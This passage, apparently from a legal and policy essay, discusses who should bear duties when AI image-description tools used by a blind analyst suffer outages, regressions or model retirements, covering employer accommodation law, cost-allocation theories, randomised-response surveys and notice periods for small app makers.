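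Governments are also large customers. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act generally requires federal agencies to buy technology that disabled employees can use. Agencies could ask suppliers to give long notice before retiring a model, offer pinned versions and provide test results for image descriptions. An eight-person app maker has little chance of getting such terms from a large developer, but a government might get them. The developer may then find it easier to give every customer the same notice than to run a separate system for one.

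### An outage, a regression and a retirement

The party that could prevent the harm is often not the one that has to deal with it.

| Failure | Who could have prevented the harm | Who must act under current law | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Developer or app maker | Employer, if outages make the app ineffective | Analyst and employer |
| Regression | Developer or app maker | Employer, once it knows | Analyst and employer |
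| Retirement | Developer and app maker | Employer | Employer, or analyst if nothing else works |

Suppose the developer's servers fail for three hours on the morning of the consultancy's client meeting. The developer might have prevented the failure, the app maker could have arranged for a second model to take over, and the consultancy could have had a colleague ready to read the charts. A single outage would probably not put the consultancy in breach of its duty, but if outages happened weekly, it might have to find another tool. If the app maker's contract gives it a 10% credit on a monthly bill of $2,000, it gets $200, which would be 20 cents each if shared among 1,000 customers.

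After an update, the app starts matching colours in a chart to the wrong companies, and the analyst sends a client the wrong market shares. The developer and the app maker could have found the fault by testing the new version on charts. The consultancy could not have prevented the fault, but it could have had a sighted colleague check important figures. If it dismissed the analyst over the mistake, the analyst might have a claim in Britain for unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability. The consultancy would then have to show that dismissal was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. This would be hard if it had known that the analyst could not check the app's descriptions.

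If the developer retires the model with 60 days' notice, the app maker may spend 30 days testing a replacement before it tells customers. The consultancy then has 30 days to find another tool if the replacement is bad at charts. The app maker could avoid this by telling customers the retirement date at once. The developer could help more by giving six months' notice.

### If the analyst breaks the employer's rules

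In a variation of this case, the consultancy forbids staff to put client data into outside AI tools, and the analyst pays for the app personally and uses it on a private phone. Shock and Silverman found that 28% of workers in their sample had workplace rules on AI. Blind workers wanted to use tools such as Be My Eyes and Aira, but privacy rules got in the way, and some people used forbidden tools on another device. Many disabled workers also have no employer-provided AI to use instead.

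Under the ADA, a worker generally has to ask for an accommodation. But the EEOC expects an employer to raise the matter first if it knows of the disability and the problem, and has reason to know that the disability prevents the worker from asking. Blindness doesn't normally prevent a worker from asking, so an American consultancy might have no duty to accommodate the analyst until the analyst asked.

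*Ms S Burns v Gitpod GMBH* (2025) explains that in Britain the duty does not arise if the employer neither knew nor could reasonably have known of the disability and the likely disadvantage. The consultancy would have a weak case for this exception because it knows that the analyst is blind and that clients send pictures of charts. It should realise that the analyst needs some way to read them, even if it has never heard of the app.

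The consultancy may discipline the analyst for breaking a rule that it applies to everyone and needs for its business. The EEOC says an employer does not have to excuse past misconduct. Unless the penalty is dismissal, however, the employer must consider an accommodation that would let the worker follow the rule in future. The analyst would therefore be much safer asking for an approved tool before anyone discovers the app.

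The secrecy also makes each failure worse. During an outage, the analyst cannot explain a late report without admitting to the breach. After a regression, a colleague who might have checked the charts does not know they came from an AI tool. However, the app maker can now warn the analyst directly because it has the analyst's own email address, whereas a notice to the consultancy might have reached only the IT department.

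Shock and Silverman recommend that employers allow AI for particular access tasks and choose the tool and settings together with the worker. They also recommend models that run on the user's device or in a closed system, where appropriate. A model on the analyst's laptop would remove much of the conflict with client confidentiality, although it might describe charts less well.

### Four ways to assign the duties

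The law could give each duty to whoever has most control over the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. That party is the app maker for a badly written hidden instruction in the app, the employer for a blocked permission on a work laptop, and usually the developer for a fault in the model. This rule gives the party best placed to prevent a harm a reason to do so, but control is often shared. When a developer's outage disables an app, for example, the app maker also contributed by relying on one model.

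A rule that assigned duties based on knowledge would put most of them on the employer, which knows the analyst but cannot change the model. Developers may know much less. Moharana and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI at one large technology company, and found that the company had gaps in its data about disabled users and relied on informal groups of volunteers to fill them. The rule would have to cover what a company ought to know, or companies could use such gaps as a defence.

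Profit is a worse guide to dividing the duties. If the analyst sends ten charts a day for 250 days a year and the developer charges a fifth of a cent for each, the developer receives $5 a year, while the app maker receives $240. A rule based on revenue would place nearly all the responsibility on the app maker, although the developer decides when the model changes. A rule based on profit would excuse any company that was losing money, however many people depended on it.

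Finally, the law could place costs on whoever can spread them most widely. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that manufacturers could insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A $20,000 test of image descriptions would cost an app maker with 1,000 customers $20 per customer, but it would cost a developer with ten million subscribers a fifth of a cent per subscriber. Governments can spread costs even more widely through taxes. But a developer has less reason to prevent failures if taxpayers pay for them.

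Control seems the best basis for assigning duties to prevent failures and give notice. The ability to spread costs is more useful for deciding who pays for help that users still need after everyone has taken reasonable care, such as a human reader while the analyst learns a new app. Knowledge matters most for deciding how quickly a company must act, since one that has heard from users who depend on its product has less excuse for delay.

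### Finding dependent users without making them disclose a disability

A developer needs to know roughly how many people depend on a model to decide how long to keep it, and needs a way to warn them. Neither requires a list of disabled users.

The simplest way to warn people is to warn everyone who uses the function. An app could also offer a setting such as "I rely on image descriptions. Tell me before they change." Anyone could turn it on without giving a reason. Some people who could manage without the function would turn it on too, but sending them an extra email costs almost nothing.

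To estimate the number of dependent users, a developer could use randomised response, a survey method that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In one version, the survey asks people whether they could do their job without image descriptions, and tells each of them to toss a coin in private first. Those who get heads answer "no" whatever the truth, and the rest answer honestly. Nobody can tell from one person's "no" whether that person depends on the tool. If *λ* is the share who answer "no", the share who depend on it is:

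*π = 2λ − 1*

If 51.5% of 100,000 people answer "no", about 3% depend on the function, with a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. With only 1,000 answers, the margin would be about six points, so the method suits a large developer better than a small app maker. It also assumes that people follow the instructions.

App makers can help by giving the developer usage totals instead of customers' names. The maker of an app for blind people might report that 4,000 customers use a certain model for image descriptions every week. The developer would not learn how many of them had a fallback, but would know to take care when retiring the model. An employer could likewise tell the app maker that some of its licences serve as accommodations, but it should not do so if it has only one licence, because the app maker could then work out who the disabled employee was.

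Guessing from people's behaviour whether they are disabled is more dangerous than asking them. A phone app can often detect that a screen reader is running, which is useful for adjusting the display. But if the developer stored that information with the customer's name, it would create a record of probable disability without having asked. The record could leak, or a later owner of the company could use it for advertising.

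### What small app makers can bear

An eight-person app maker cannot do everything a large developer can, which is why the European Accessibility Act exempts service providers with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets. But a sudden change harms the analyst just as much when the app comes from a small company.

Some duties cost a small company very little, such as naming the model behind its app, telling customers the model's retirement date the day the company learns it, and letting them download their saved instructions. Keeping a second model ready costs more, because someone has to set it up and check that it describes charts properly. Regulators could require the cheap measures from every app maker and the expensive ones only from companies above a certain size, or they could pay small companies that serve disabled people to provide the expensive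 ones.

An app maker cannot give users more notice than it receives from the developer. If a law required app makers to give users 90 days' notice, they could not comply when a developer gave them less than a month, as Google has done. The law would also have to require developers to notify app makers earlier. If app makers need 30 days to test a replacement before they can tell users how it will differ, developers would have to give at least 120 days' notice.
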